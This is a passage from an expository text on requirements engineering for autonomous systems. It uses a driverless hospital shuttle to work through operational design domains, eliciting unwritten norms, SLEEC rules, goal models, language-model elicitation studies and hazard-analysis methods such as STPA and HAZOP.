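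The last column often leads to new requirements. The fog limit depends on a roadside sensor and a radio link, so the team must either bring both inside the boundary or write assumptions about them. Horses can still be on the road even if the domain excludes horse riders, so the shuttle has to recognise a horse to detect that the shuttle has left its domain. The team also needs to define "pedestrian". Hussain and colleagues ask whether the word covers people in wheelchairs, and Hawkins and colleagues recommend listing children separately from adults for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area.

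"Light rain" also needs a more precise definition. ISO gives its usual meaning as less than 2.5 mm/h, but that figure is incomplete without a period of time. Ten minutes of rain at 15 mm/h followed by fifty dry minutes averages 2.5 mm/h over the hour, although 15 mm/h is heavy rain on Khastgir's scale. Khastgir requires the developer to state the period and area the figure covers, because rainfall can change within seconds and over tens of metres. A better limit for the shuttle would be "no more than 2.5 mm/h at the vehicle, averaged over any one minute".

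The shuttle still has to measure rain intensity. A common type of rain gauge has a bucket that tips after every 0.2 mm of rain. At 2.5 mm/h it tips about once every five minutes, which is too slow for a one-minute average. An optical sensor like those that control windscreen wipers responds faster but measures rain only indirectly. Hawkins and colleagues accept a substitute like this in a similar example, where a car treats the switch to rapid wiping as the edge of its domain. This is safe there because rapid wiping starts at a lower intensity than the domain's limit.

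Suppose the shuttle's sensor is accurate to within 0.5 mm/h. A reading of 2.2 could then mean anything from 1.7 to 2.7. If the requirement is to keep running at up to 2.5 and to stop above it, the four-variable model shows that no program can comply, because the same reading can call for either action. The team can solve this by leaving a gap in the requirement:

- The shuttle must stop when the true rate exceeds 2.5 mm/h.
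- It must keep running when the true rate is below 1.5 mm/h.
- It may do either in between.

A program that stops the shuttle when the reading exceeds 2.0 now meets the requirement in every case, but the shuttle will sometimes stop in rain it could have handled. A more accurate sensor would reduce these unnecessary stops, so the team can weigh the cost of the sensor against the lost service.

### Detecting the edge and leaving safely

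ISO distinguishes a system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, from two other sets of conditions. The target operational domain is everything that can occur where the operator plans to run the system, such as the full range of weather and traffic on the hospital loop. The current operational domain is what surrounds the vehicle at a given moment. A city buying a shuttle service could require the design domain to cover the whole target domain, which would be ideal, but ISO acknowledges that no written domain covers everything that can occur in a real place.

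The operational design domain is an unusual kind of assumption because the system must detect when it no longer holds. The A320's designers assumed that crews would land at about the normal speed, and the braking logic did not check whether they had. A shuttle's developers may assume light rain only if the shuttle also detects heavier rain and responds safely. Hawkins and colleagues therefore split the safety argument into two claims, one for operation inside the domain and one for operation outside it.

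The vehicle has to continuously compare current conditions with the permitted ones, and ISO expects it to predict an exit from them early enough to act. It can then stop in a safe state, ask a person who is ready to drive to take over, or continue in a reduced mode, such as at a lower speed. ISO sets no detailed requirements for the monitoring, so developers have to work those out for each system.

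The shuttle can stop quickly, but reaching a good place to stop takes longer. Hussain and colleagues limit braking in a minimal risk manoeuvre to 4 m/s² unless there is a severe failure, and at that rate a shuttle travelling at 25 km/h stops in about six metres. If the nearest lay-by can be 400 metres away, the shuttle needs about a minute and a half to reach it at its wet-weather speed of 15 km/h. It must either predict heavy rain that far ahead or be able to drive safely in it for that long. ISO allows a domain to include a time limit, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. That would give the shuttle enough time to reach the lay-by, but the developers would have to show that it can drive safely in heavy rain for two minutes.

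Handing control to a person is often slower still. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that a driver took around 35 seconds to regain stable control of the steering. A car at 70 km/h covers about 680 metres in that time. They add that people are poor at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and that drivers lose skill when they seldom drive.

If the rain hovers around the limit, the shuttle could stop and restart every few seconds. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold for restarting than for stopping, or a minimum wait before restarting. The requirement to keep running in very light rain must then allow for the wait. Hawkins and colleagues advise teams to check what happens as the system approaches and crosses the edge of its operating environment in both directions, including whether it recognises the edge too early, too late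 or wrongly. Some edges are vague, as in their example of a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, and meets rain that gradually turns to sleet and then to snow.

When a system leaves its operating domain, the right response also depends on the conditions outside it. A submersible that sinks too deep can rise back into its domain, but a car that meets weather outside its domain cannot change the weather. A drone that a storm has blown out to sea should not follow its usual instruction to land.

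### How wide to make the domain

A team cannot practically avoid surprises by testing every combination of operating conditions. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute of simulation per combination, one computer would need about two years, and a thousand computers would finish within a day. But the ISO taxonomy contains far more than ten attributes. Twenty attributes with four values each give about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take the same thousand computers some 2,000 years. Even then, one minute per combination would cover few of the countless ways the pedestrians and cars within it could move.

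Testers can save effort by covering every pair of values instead. Ten attributes with four values each contain 720 such pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. These tests find faults that two conditions cause together, but they can miss faults that need three or more, such as the combination of speed, tailwind and a lowered wing that delayed braking at Warsaw.

Developers therefore write the domain as separate limits, with extra rules for the interactions they know about. This method is weak because it permits the worst conditions in the domain, where several attributes reach their limits at once. The shuttle's table allows 2.5 mm/h of rain and 200-metre visibility together, even if the team has only considered them separately. Khastgir warns developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain with strong wind.

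Hawkins and colleagues point out that too little detail in a domain description hides differences that affect safety, while too much makes analysis unmanageable. A description for an office robot that lists only "walls" and "doors" omits that some laser scanners cannot detect translucent walls or doors. The team should add the material of the walls, but not their colour unless a sensor responds to it.

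A narrower domain reduces this work. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues observe in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) that most automated driving systems being considered for deployment rely on a carefully limited domain to make specifying their behaviour feasible. A narrow domain can also reduce how often the system meets a hazard, which can affect its assurance level. Sometimes the domain must be limited to what the evidence covers. Hawkins and colleagues describe a tumour detector that is usable only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because the training data cover only those ages.

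Narrowing the operating domain can make a system less useful. A shuttle that stops in moderate rain is little use to hospital patients in a wet climate. Every exit from the domain also carries risk. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that can navigate by itself only in wide channels. On a waterway of varying width, it would repeatedly hand control to the crew and take it back, and each handover could go wrong. Shrinking a domain moves risk from driving to stopping and handing over, and beyond some point the total may rise. A sensible domain has edges that the system reaches rarely and can predict, even if this means doing extra work to permit moderate rain.

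### Helpers and other road users

Even a complete operational design domain omits some assumptions. ISO excludes the role of the human driver or dispatcher from the domain, though it requires a description they can understand. A team that records the environment only in the domain can therefore overlook the people who keep the system working.

Suppose one remote operator looks after ten shuttles and needs three minutes to help each one. This works well when shuttles stop for unrelated reasons, but a rainstorm can push all ten out of their operating domain at once, and the operator will then need half an hour to help them all. The table of weather limits does not show this problem. Analysts will find it only if they include the operator in the system boundary and consider what happens when it rains.

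Assumptions about other road users are just as easy to leave unwritten. The domain may include cars without specifying how their drivers behave. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the UK Highway Code's rule against pulling out in a way that makes another driver slow down. A developer cannot make this rule precise without assuming something about what the other driver might do, and the system's safety is in doubt if that assumption fails.

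The shuttle faces this problem whenever it leaves a stop. If it needs six seconds to pull out and get clear, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 83 metres in that time, and one at 70 km/h covers 117 metres. A sensor with a range of 100 metres is adequate only if drivers stay close to a 50 km/h limit. Unless the team writes that assumption down, nobody will measure the traffic on the road outside the hospital. If measurements show that drivers often reach 70 km/h, the team can fit a longer-range sensor or move the stop.

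Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that this difficulty comes from operating in an open world, whether or not the vehicle uses machine learning. They also argue that developers need to keep checking and updating their written assumptions after deployment.

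## Finding out how the system should behave

A good bus driver waits for a passenger with a walking stick to sit down before pulling away. The bus company may never have written this down, because it hires people who would do it anyway. A driverless shuttle will wait only if someone makes it a requirement.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) observes that we expect human decision-makers to act reasonably, but that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to state as requirements. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) notes that the "obvious" things an operator would never do tend to go unrecorded. Everyone assumes that a trained driver or pilot will behave professionally, and no system requirement spells out what that involves.

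Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic control system that has to keep the airspace free of conflicts. It could comply by grounding every aircraft. No human controller would try this, so nobody thinks to forbid it. They suggest that regulators also state how busy the system must be, for instance by setting the longest acceptable wait for take-off. The shuttle needs a similar requirement, because otherwise it could avoid hitting anyone by never leaving its depot.

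### Asking people and watching them

Interviews and workshops are good ways to learn people's reasons, priorities and complaints. The developers of ALMI, a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home, worked out its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*). Leahy and colleagues point out that autonomous systems also affect people whom engineers seldom had to consult before, such as bystanders. The shuttle affects cyclists and people crossing the road as well as passengers.

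Experts can sometimes supply the rules directly. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes DAISY, a prototype that supports triage in hospital emergency departments by applying rules that clinicians specified. DAISY only suggests diagnoses and tests, and a clinician makes the final judgement. The rules can therefore leave out the part of the job that clinicians would find hardest to put into words, whereas a shuttle with nobody on board has no person to fill that gap.

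In interviews, people leave out things they no longer notice themselves doing. A driver who is asked how to pull away from a stop will probably mention mirrors and signals, but not the glance down the aisle. It can help to ask about particular occasions, such as the last time the driver decided to wait.

Watching drivers at work would reveal the glance but not the reason for it, and it is a slow way to learn about rare events. An observer who rides along on 300 journeys has only about a one-in-four chance of seeing something that happens on one journey in 1,000. Recordings from a fleet cover far more journeys, and analysts can show a clip to the driver and ask what prompted the decision.

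Some researchers want machines to learn the rules from such observations. The review *Norm mining, identification, and detection* argues that nobody can specify every norm by hand for a large and changing environment, partly because norms differ between cultures and situations and change over time. This is a fair point about scale, but a recording shows what people do, which may not be what they ought to do. If most recorded drivers pull away while passengers are still standing, a system that learns from them will do the same, so someone still has to decide which habits it should keep.

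Another starting point, which Fisher and colleagues propose for jobs that need a licence, is how people qualify for them. A pilot's licence covers physical skill, knowledge of the aircraft and knowledge of the rules, and each suggests requirements for the software. The form of the test may have to change, because a program could memorise the answers to a written exam without being able to apply them.

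The more productive part of their method is to list what the licence does not test because every candidate has it. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, recognises a bad noise without having heard it before, and wants to stay alive. A pilot would also notice a wing coming off, so there is no requirement for the operator to keep checking that both wings are attached. An autonomous system would need a way to detect that fault and then avoid manoeuvres that need both wings. But the list could go on indefinitely, and the people compiling it share the common sense they are trying to record, which can make it hard for them to notice.

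Simulations and prototypes let people react to the system's behaviour rather than to a written description of it. A passenger who has no opinion about an acceleration of 1.5 m/s² may have a strong one after feeling it on a ride. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* recommends involving a range of stakeholders, because they may disagree about what is safe enough, and suggests using simulation to show them the specified behaviour. *AIC approach for intelligent systems requirements elicitation* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) works through scenarios on paper and includes opportunities as well as hazards. Considering opportunities could prompt a team to ask what the shuttle should do when it is running early and detects someone hurrying to the stop.

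A simulation contains only what its builders thought to include. Farrell and colleagues report on a robot arm that grasps space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the arm, such as how it should choose a grasping point and limit its force. Experiments with the physical arm exposed gaps in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

### What the law leaves open

Law is the one source of requirements that developers can't ignore. Much of it is already written down, but legislators wrote it for people. Fisher and colleagues note that regulations need much human interpretation and assume human abilities and attitudes.

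Consider the distance a vehicle must keep from the one in front. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a "sufficient distance" to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead suddenly slows down or stops. A developer has to turn this into a number of metres. If both vehicles brake until they stop, and the one behind brakes no harder than the one in front, the smallest gap that avoids a collision is

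d = vt + v²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the vehicle behind, t is its reaction time and b is its braking rate. The vehicle in front travels at speed u and brakes at rate B.

Suppose the shuttle is following a car, both are travelling at 25 km/h, and the shuttle reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s². The answer depends on how suddenly the car might stop:

| Reading of "sufficient distance" | Gap |
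|---|---|
| The car brakes no harder than the shuttle | 3.5 m |
| The car brakes at 8 m/s², a hard emergency stop | 6.5 m |
| The car stops dead, for instance by hitting something | 9.5 m |
| The two-second gap that Britain's Highway Code advises | 13.9 m |

The largest gap is four times the smallest, and a lawyer could defend several of these readings. The largest is not necessarily the best, because other drivers may pull into a 14-metre gap in slow traffic. The shuttle would then have to drop back, and another driver might pull in.

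Legislators can leave the term open because a court can decide afterwards whether a particular driver was too close, given the weather, the traffic and what the driver could see, but the developer has to decide beforehand, for every journey. As with pulling out from a stop, the developer also has to make an assumption about other drivers, here how hard their cars can brake.

Rules also have exceptions that people apply without being told. For example, a driver may cross to the wrong side of the road to get round an obstacle. Fisher and colleagues therefore want developers to ask which rules the system may break, when, and which rules matter more than others. In one of their examples, a drone that is about to crash can either come down on a populated place inside its permitted area or leave that area and come down where nobody lives. It should leave, and its remote operator should tell air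 traffic control.

An engineer's own idea of a justified exception may not match how the system should behave. For example, when Fisher and colleagues wrote, German law did not allow drivers to break the speed limit even in a life-threatening emergency, on the grounds that nobody should endanger one life to save another.

### The careful and competent driver

When lawmakers cannot list every behaviour they want, they can use a person who would behave well as the standard. For example, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

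This sets a higher standard than average driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Judges and the public can also picture such a driver. But the developer still has to work out what that driver would do, which can be just as hard as deciding what the vehicle should do.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, goes further and gives a numerical model of a driver that engineers can test a vehicle against. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then 0.6 seconds to build up to a deceleration of 0.774 g. From 60 km/h, that driver stops in about 42 metres.

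The model is usable because it is narrow. It times the driver's reaction from the moment the other car visibly moves across. By then, a careful human driver has often seen the car closing on a slow lorry, guessed that it will pull out, and eased off. A system could therefore match the modelled driver's reactions and still be worse than a careful driver at avoiding dangerous situations.

The requirement also leaves undefined whether the comparison with careful drivers applies to each situation or only to the total number of crashes. If only the total counts, a shuttle that has half as many crashes as careful drivers would pass, even if it occasionally drove into a flooded underpass that any of them would have avoided. The total is also difficult to measure, because crash records do not separate careful drivers from careless ones.

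It is also unclear whether the imaginary driver is limited to human eyesight. A shuttle with sensors on every side can detect a cyclist in what would be a driver's blind spot, so it would be odd to excuse a collision because a careful person could not have seen the cyclist. The benchmark is about road safety, so it gives little help in deciding how courteous the shuttle should be or how long it should wait at the stop.

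### Rules with exceptions

Developers of care robots face the same difficulty but have no highway code to start from. One structured method produces SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the process for a robot that helps a person get dressed at home.

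The process begins with a group that may include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and roboticists. They choose the principles that matter for the task, such as privacy and autonomy (here meaning the user's right to decide). Next they find a concrete proxy for each principle and connect it to something the robot can do. For example, consent can be a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can use voice recognition to detect consent. The group derives simple rules from these connections. They then look for concerns that each rule raises, resolve conflicts by adding exceptions, and check the amended rule until they find no new concerns.

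Their main example starts with the rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, which respects the user's autonomy. Someone points out that the user may be undressed, so the group adds an exception under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. Because a refusal might upset the user badly, the group then adds a second exception, under which the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

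The order of exceptions matters in the rule language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, because the outermost exception whose condition is true determines the response. The group judged that preventing distress mattered more than privacy, so the exception for distress is outermost, and the system opens the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed. The method is valuable because it puts this judgement in writing, where a carer or a relative can object to it.

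One objection is that the second exception applies regardless of why the user is distressed. If an undressed user who is already upset about something else asks for the curtains to be opened, the system will open them without giving the explanation that might have changed the user's mind.

The exceptions also create new requirements for the robot. It has to recognise that a person is undressed, which probably means pointing a camera at them, so a rule meant to protect privacy also threatens it. It has to recognise distress, and Townsend and colleagues note that emotion recognition may bring a legal duty to tell the user about it. "Highly distressed" is also a matter of degree. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) represents SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which suits such terms because a statement can be partly true, but someone must still decide how much distress triggers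 the exception.

Rules that look sensible separately can conflict. Calinescu and colleagues give two for the ALMI robot, which in plain English are:

- **Smoke:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- **Fall:** when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree to it, in which case do not call for four minutes.

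Suppose a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, and the fall rule forbids any call before the fourth. The robot must break one of them. Calinescu and colleagues found the conflict with a logic tool and propose cutting the ban to one minute. (Their discussion gives the original ban as three minutes, not four, but the rules still conflict at that length.)

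The shorter ban removes the contradiction, since a call at two minutes now satisfies both rules, but it weakens the refusal in every case, including falls where nothing is burning. After one minute, the robot may make the call even if the person has clearly refused it. An exception for smoke in the fall rule would have kept the longer ban for everyone else. Calinescu and colleagues mention giving the smoke alarm priority when the robot is running, which is closer to what most people would want.

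The fall rule has a worse flaw. It forbids the robot to call for help without the person's agreement, so the robot may not call when the person is unconscious and help is most urgent. Any carer would know to call anyway, which is presumably why nobody wrote down the exception. The corrected rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. A tool also found this flaw, but it can only check a rule against behaviours that people have said must remain possible. It would have missed the flaw if nobody had thought of helping an unresponsive person.

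Townsend and colleagues call their process a "proof of concept", and they did not test whether it finds more than ordinary interviews would. They accept that stakeholders will sometimes fail to agree and that no list of exceptions can be complete, so they advise stopping when further refinement would add no confidence. Calinescu and colleagues would also stop if the group cannot reach a stable set of rules and abilities, and they regard cancelling the robot as a valid result.

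### Goals and who must achieve them

SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that they do not set the system's overall objectives. Goal models start from those objectives. The best-known method is KAOS, which van Lamsweerde and others developed from the early 1990s. The analyst writes down a goal, asks *how* to achieve it to find its sub-goals, and asks *why* it matters to find the larger goal it serves. The analyst keeps dividing a goal until a single person or component can be responsible for each part.

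The passenger with the walking stick gives a small example:

- **Goal:** no passenger falls when the shuttle moves off.
  - The shuttle stays still until every passenger is seated or holding on.
    - The shuttle detects anyone who is standing without a hold. *(Shuttle)*
    - The shuttle asks that person to sit down or hold on. *(Shuttle)*
    - The passenger does so. *(Passenger)*
    - The shuttle does not move off before then. *(Shuttle)*
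  - The shuttle accelerates gently enough for a person with a hold to stay upright. *(Shuttle)*

The parts marked "Shuttle" are specifications, although KAOS calls them requirements, and the passenger's part is an expectation. Asking why the top goal matters also helps. Passengers should not fall because they should arrive uninjured, and that larger goal covers emergency braking, which the top goal left out.

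KAOS then has the analyst look for obstacles by supposing that each part fails. The passenger may be holding a baby and have no free hand. A group of teenagers may refuse to sit. The camera may mistake a coat over a seat for a person, so that the shuttle never leaves. The analyst must decide how to handle each obstacle, such as how long to wait before contacting the remote operator. This is a more disciplined way to look for missing requirements than asking people what else they can think of, but it still depends on someone thinking of each obstacle.

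Vassev and Hinchey adapted goal models to autonomous spacecraft at Lero, an Irish software research centre, in a project with the European Space Agency. Their method, autonomy requirements engineering (ARE), starts with an ordinary goal model. The analyst then takes each goal and asks what the system must do for itself when something threatens that goal. A prepared list for the type of mission supplies the first answers. For a remote-sensing satellite in low polar orbit, the list has four:

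- reach the target orbit and adapt to disturbances
- detect radiation and move away from it
- decide which task to do next
- replan operations after a fault or a loss of performance

The analyst adapts these to the particular goal and works out what supports them. For example, a satellite may have to photograph a certain region every day. To protect itself from radiation, it needs data on what level is harmful, a sensor to measure the level, and a way to tell from the readings when it is in danger. Moving away may mean missing that day's photograph, so the two goals can conflict and someone must decide which comes first. On an ordinary satellite, ground controllers could make that choice on the day.

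Some of these supporting requirements, such as being robust to communication delays, are what Vassev and Hinchey call soft goals. A soft goal has no clear point at which it is achieved, so the team has to specify what degree is good enough, for example as a probability.

Vassev and Hinchey tried ARE on BepiColombo, a mission to Mercury. ARE's prepared list draws on earlier missions, so a team does not have to identify hazards such as radiation from scratch. But the list covers ways for a machine to keep itself working, and would not lead a team to a requirement like the one about the curtains. A team building a care robot or a shuttle would need to write its own list or combine ARE with something like SLEEC.

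### Language models as interviewers and drafters

Since 2025, researchers have tested large language models on several parts of this work, and the results vary widely by task. The models tested were weaker than those available in late 2026, so the scores are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what current models can do.

Seven models did badly when they interviewed a simulated customer about 101 website projects in *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The customer began with a short request and held back details that the interviewer had to draw out. The best model found 32% of these details. Models did moderately well at finding out what a site should contain and how people should use it, but found almost nothing about visual style. Prompting them to reason step by step shortened the interviews without reliably uncovering more.

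Another language model played the customer, which could have distorted the results. Jin and colleagues checked it against 33 real interviews and found that it agreed substantially with real users about when to reveal a detail. A larger difference from the shuttle is that these details were preferences a customer could state if asked, while a driver's glance down the aisle is harder to elicit.

Models did much better with interviews that people had already held. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) gave a model the transcripts of twelve interviews, each about an hour long, at a cybersecurity company. One researcher listed the requirements that people had stated outright, and experts at the company checked the list. The researchers tried four settings for how varied the model's output was. At the best setting,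 the model found every requirement on the list, but 27% of what it produced was not on the list. At the worst setting, that share was 59%. The researchers compared the settings on the same twelve transcripts, so the 27% is probably a little lower than it would be on new interviews.

They also asked the model to infer unstated needs from a description of the company's software tools. Two experts at the company judged that, on average, 75% of these suggestions could usefully automate work or save time. This is the most encouraging result for unstated knowledge, but the experts were rating ideas for saving office time, where a bad suggestion does little harm. Their ratings also don't measure how many needs the model missed.

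Asking several models does not solve that problem. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026), five models wrote 84 security requirements for a training environment, and 27 remained after researchers merged the duplicates. Models with similar training can overlook the same things, so agreement between them does not necessarily confirm that they are right.

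Models also leave out information in work closer to physical systems. *Automated Concern Extraction from Textual Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) tested how well models extract devices, requirements and their interactions from existing documents. The models clearly beat older methods but often missed interactions that the text only implied. One model recorded "to monitor and control a home" when the requirement concerned the home's temperature. *SAFARI* (2026) found that nine models also left out critical context in hazard analysis for cars.

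*From Law to Gherkin* (2025) used models to turn food-safety regulations into Gherkin, a structured format for describing how software should behave. It found that omissions and invented content remained notable risks, and it recommends that a person check the output, especially where a mistake could hurt someone.

Invented requirements and omissions need different checks. An expert can spot an invented requirement by reading the draft and cross it out, but to find an omission the expert has to go back to the regulation, the transcript or the stakeholders. A team that uses a model to save time on drafting should expect to spend some of that time looking for missing requirements.

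## Deriving safety requirements from hazards and setting the assurance level

If a shuttle's doors close on a rucksack strap three millimetres thick, the door switch may still indicate "closed", and the shuttle may pull away and drag the passenger along. Passengers are unlikely to ask for a requirement that prevents this. A team is more likely to find the danger through hazard analysis, which starts from the harm and works back to the events that could lead to it. Engineers also use hazard analysis to set the assurance level, so if they miss a hazard, nobody writes the requirement to prevent it and the level may be too low.

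### From hazardous scenarios to safety requirements

The SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues leads from the operating domain to requirements on individual parts of the system. It starts with the operating context, which consists of the domain, the tasks the system performs autonomously and a set of operating scenarios. One scenario for the shuttle is a routine stop, in which it pulls in, opens its doors, lets people on and off, closes the doors and leaves.

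Analysts split each scenario into steps and mark the points where the system has to decide something. For each decision, they list what might be true of the world, what the system might believe and what it could do. The decision to leave a stop has eight combinations, including these five:

| Someone in or caught in a doorway? | Shuttle's belief | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Move off | Person falls or is dragged |
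| Yes | No | Move off | Person falls or is dragged |
| Yes | Yes | Wait | Safe |
| No | Yes | Wait | Needless delay, and a blocked stop |
| No | No | Move off | Safe |

Faulty decision logic causes the harm in the top row, and faulty sensing causes it in the next. Hawkins and colleagues leave the system's belief out of the written scenario because it is only a possible cause. They would record a single hazardous scenario in which the shuttle moves off from a stop while a person is in or caught in a doorway. A requirement that rules out this scenario covers both causes. Needless waiting can also be dangerous. In one of their examples, a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, and the vehicle behind may hit it.

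The team then writes a safe operating concept, which contains safety requirements for the whole system and a definition of "sufficiently safe". The concept may also set tighter operating limits after a fault. For example, a shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors might carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed. Hawkins and colleagues do not define "sufficiently safe". They report that the UK's Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver, and that no option won a majority.

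Designers break the requirements down at each level, or tier, of the design. For the shuttle, the result might be:

- **Whole shuttle:** the shuttle shall not move while a person, or anything attached to a person, is caught in a doorway.
- **Driving computer:** the computer shall not command movement unless the door unit reports "closed".
- **Door unit:** the unit shall report "closed" only when the gap between the doors is less than 5 mm.

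Each requirement looks like a reasonable reading of the one above it, but a door could meet the last one without detecting the strap. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the team to explain why the lower requirements preserve the intent of the higher ones, not just record a link between them. If a purchased door cannot detect a strap, the team has to change the design and reallocate the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues also repeat the hazard analysis on the design at each tier, because a system that meets all its requirements may still do something else dangerous.

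### Methods of searching for hazards

HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, is a widely used method for this kind of search. Chemical engineers developed it in the 1960s. A group applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" to each part of a design to prompt ideas about how it could deviate from its intended behaviour. Hawkins and colleagues adapt the words to perception, where "more" could mean detecting two objects when there is only one, and "other than" could mean mistaking one kind of object for another. They suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible", the latter for information that is wrong but looks right.

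SHARD, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, adapts the idea to software. Its guide words describe ways a service or message can go wrong: it can be missing, occur when it should not, come early or late, or have the wrong value.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the steps of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from commands and treats safety as a control problem. A controller gives commands based on a model of the process it controls, and an accident can happen when that model is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration produces a touchdown signal in mid-air, so the computer registers a landing and shuts off the thrusters. This is the reverse of the problem at Warsaw, where the aircraft had landed but the braking logic treated it as airborne.

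The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers triggering conditions, which could defeat a function that is working as designed. Hawkins and colleagues describe a shuttle whose cameras judge its distance from the footpath but work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so it may drive too close to people walking there even though nothing has broken. ISO 21448 complements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems and is the source of ASILs.

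Applied to the shuttle's doors, the four methods lead to different questions:

| Method | Question | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | How could the doorway check deviate from its purpose? | It reports a child as luggage |
| SHARD | How could the "doors closed" message go wrong? | It arrives before the doors have finished closing |
| STPA | When would the command to move off be unsafe? | When a strap is caught and the switch reads "closed" |
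| ISO 21448 | What conditions could defeat a working doorway camera? | A black strap against a black door seal at dusk |

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argues that the older techniques are based on the assumption that component failures cause accidents, and says controlled studies have shown that STPA finds more causal scenarios. Her criticism is fair for failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts by listing the ways each part can fail, but less fair for HAZOP, whose guide words describe deviations without specifying a cause. Finding more scenarios also doesn't show whether the extra ones matter. STPA's clearest practical advantage is that analysts can use it before a detailed design exists, because they need only a sketch of the commands and feedback.

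Teams can combine the methods. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) uses STPA to find triggering conditions for ISO 21448, starting from a single hazard that could injure or kill people. According to the paper, this narrow focus makes identifying unsafe commands more important, because analysts must derive them directly from that hazard. If they miss one, they will not look for the conditions that could trigger it.

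### One hazard taken through STPA

STPA has four steps, which lead from the strap to a written requirement as follows.

The loss this analysis aims to prevent is death or injury. The hazard is that the shuttle moves while a person, or something attached to a person, is caught in a doorway.

In the control structure model, the shuttle's driving computer commands the motors, brakes and doors. It receives feedback from the door switch, the wheel sensors and a cabin camera. A remote operator can also release the shuttle from a stop.

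**Identify unsafe control actions.** *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which a command can be hazardous. The analysts apply each of them to the command to move off:

- *The computer does not give a necessary command.* The shuttle stays where it is, which could be dangerous if it is blocking a fire engine, but does not lead to this hazard.
- *The computer gives an unsafe command.* The shuttle moves off with a strap caught in the door.
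- *The timing is wrong.* The shuttle moves off before the doors have finished closing.
- *The command lasts too long or stops too soon.* The shuttle keeps going after it has started to drag someone.

To **identify loss scenarios**, the analysts ask why the computer might move the shuttle while a strap is caught in the door. In one scenario, the soft door seal closes around the strap, the switch correctly detects a gap under 5 mm, and the computer registers the door as clear. In another, the remote operator releases the shuttle after checking a camera that does not show the outside of the door.

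The obvious requirement is that the shuttle must not move while a strap is caught. No program can meet this requirement with only the door switch, because the switch gives the same reading with or without a strap. Even if the team adds a sensor that detects a pull on the closed doors, a passenger who is standing still may not pull on the strap until the shuttle moves, so the team has to accept a little movement and limit the harm it can do.

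If the shuttle reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 4.3 metres to stop from 15 km/h, but only half a metre from 3 km/h. The team could therefore write:

> From the moment its doors close until it has travelled two metres, the shuttle shall not exceed 3 km/h. If anything pulls on a closed door during this time, the shuttle shall stop within half a metre.

This assumes that anyone attached to the door will pull on it within the first two metres. That is reasonable for a rucksack strap, but an extending dog lead can be five metres long. If the dog has boarded and its owner has not, the shuttle could reach full speed before the lead goes tight. The team could extend the slow stretch to six metres, which would add a few seconds to each departure, or keep the pull sensor active for longer and add a camera outside the door.

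A safety requirement can easily leave the difficult part undefined. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) identified 27 unsafe control actions for a fully automated car. One resulting constraint is that the driving platform must always provide "a valid trajectory" on a highway. This cannot guide a designer until someone defines "valid".

STPA also depends on the imagination of the people using it, especially when they look for loss scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal process for that step, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

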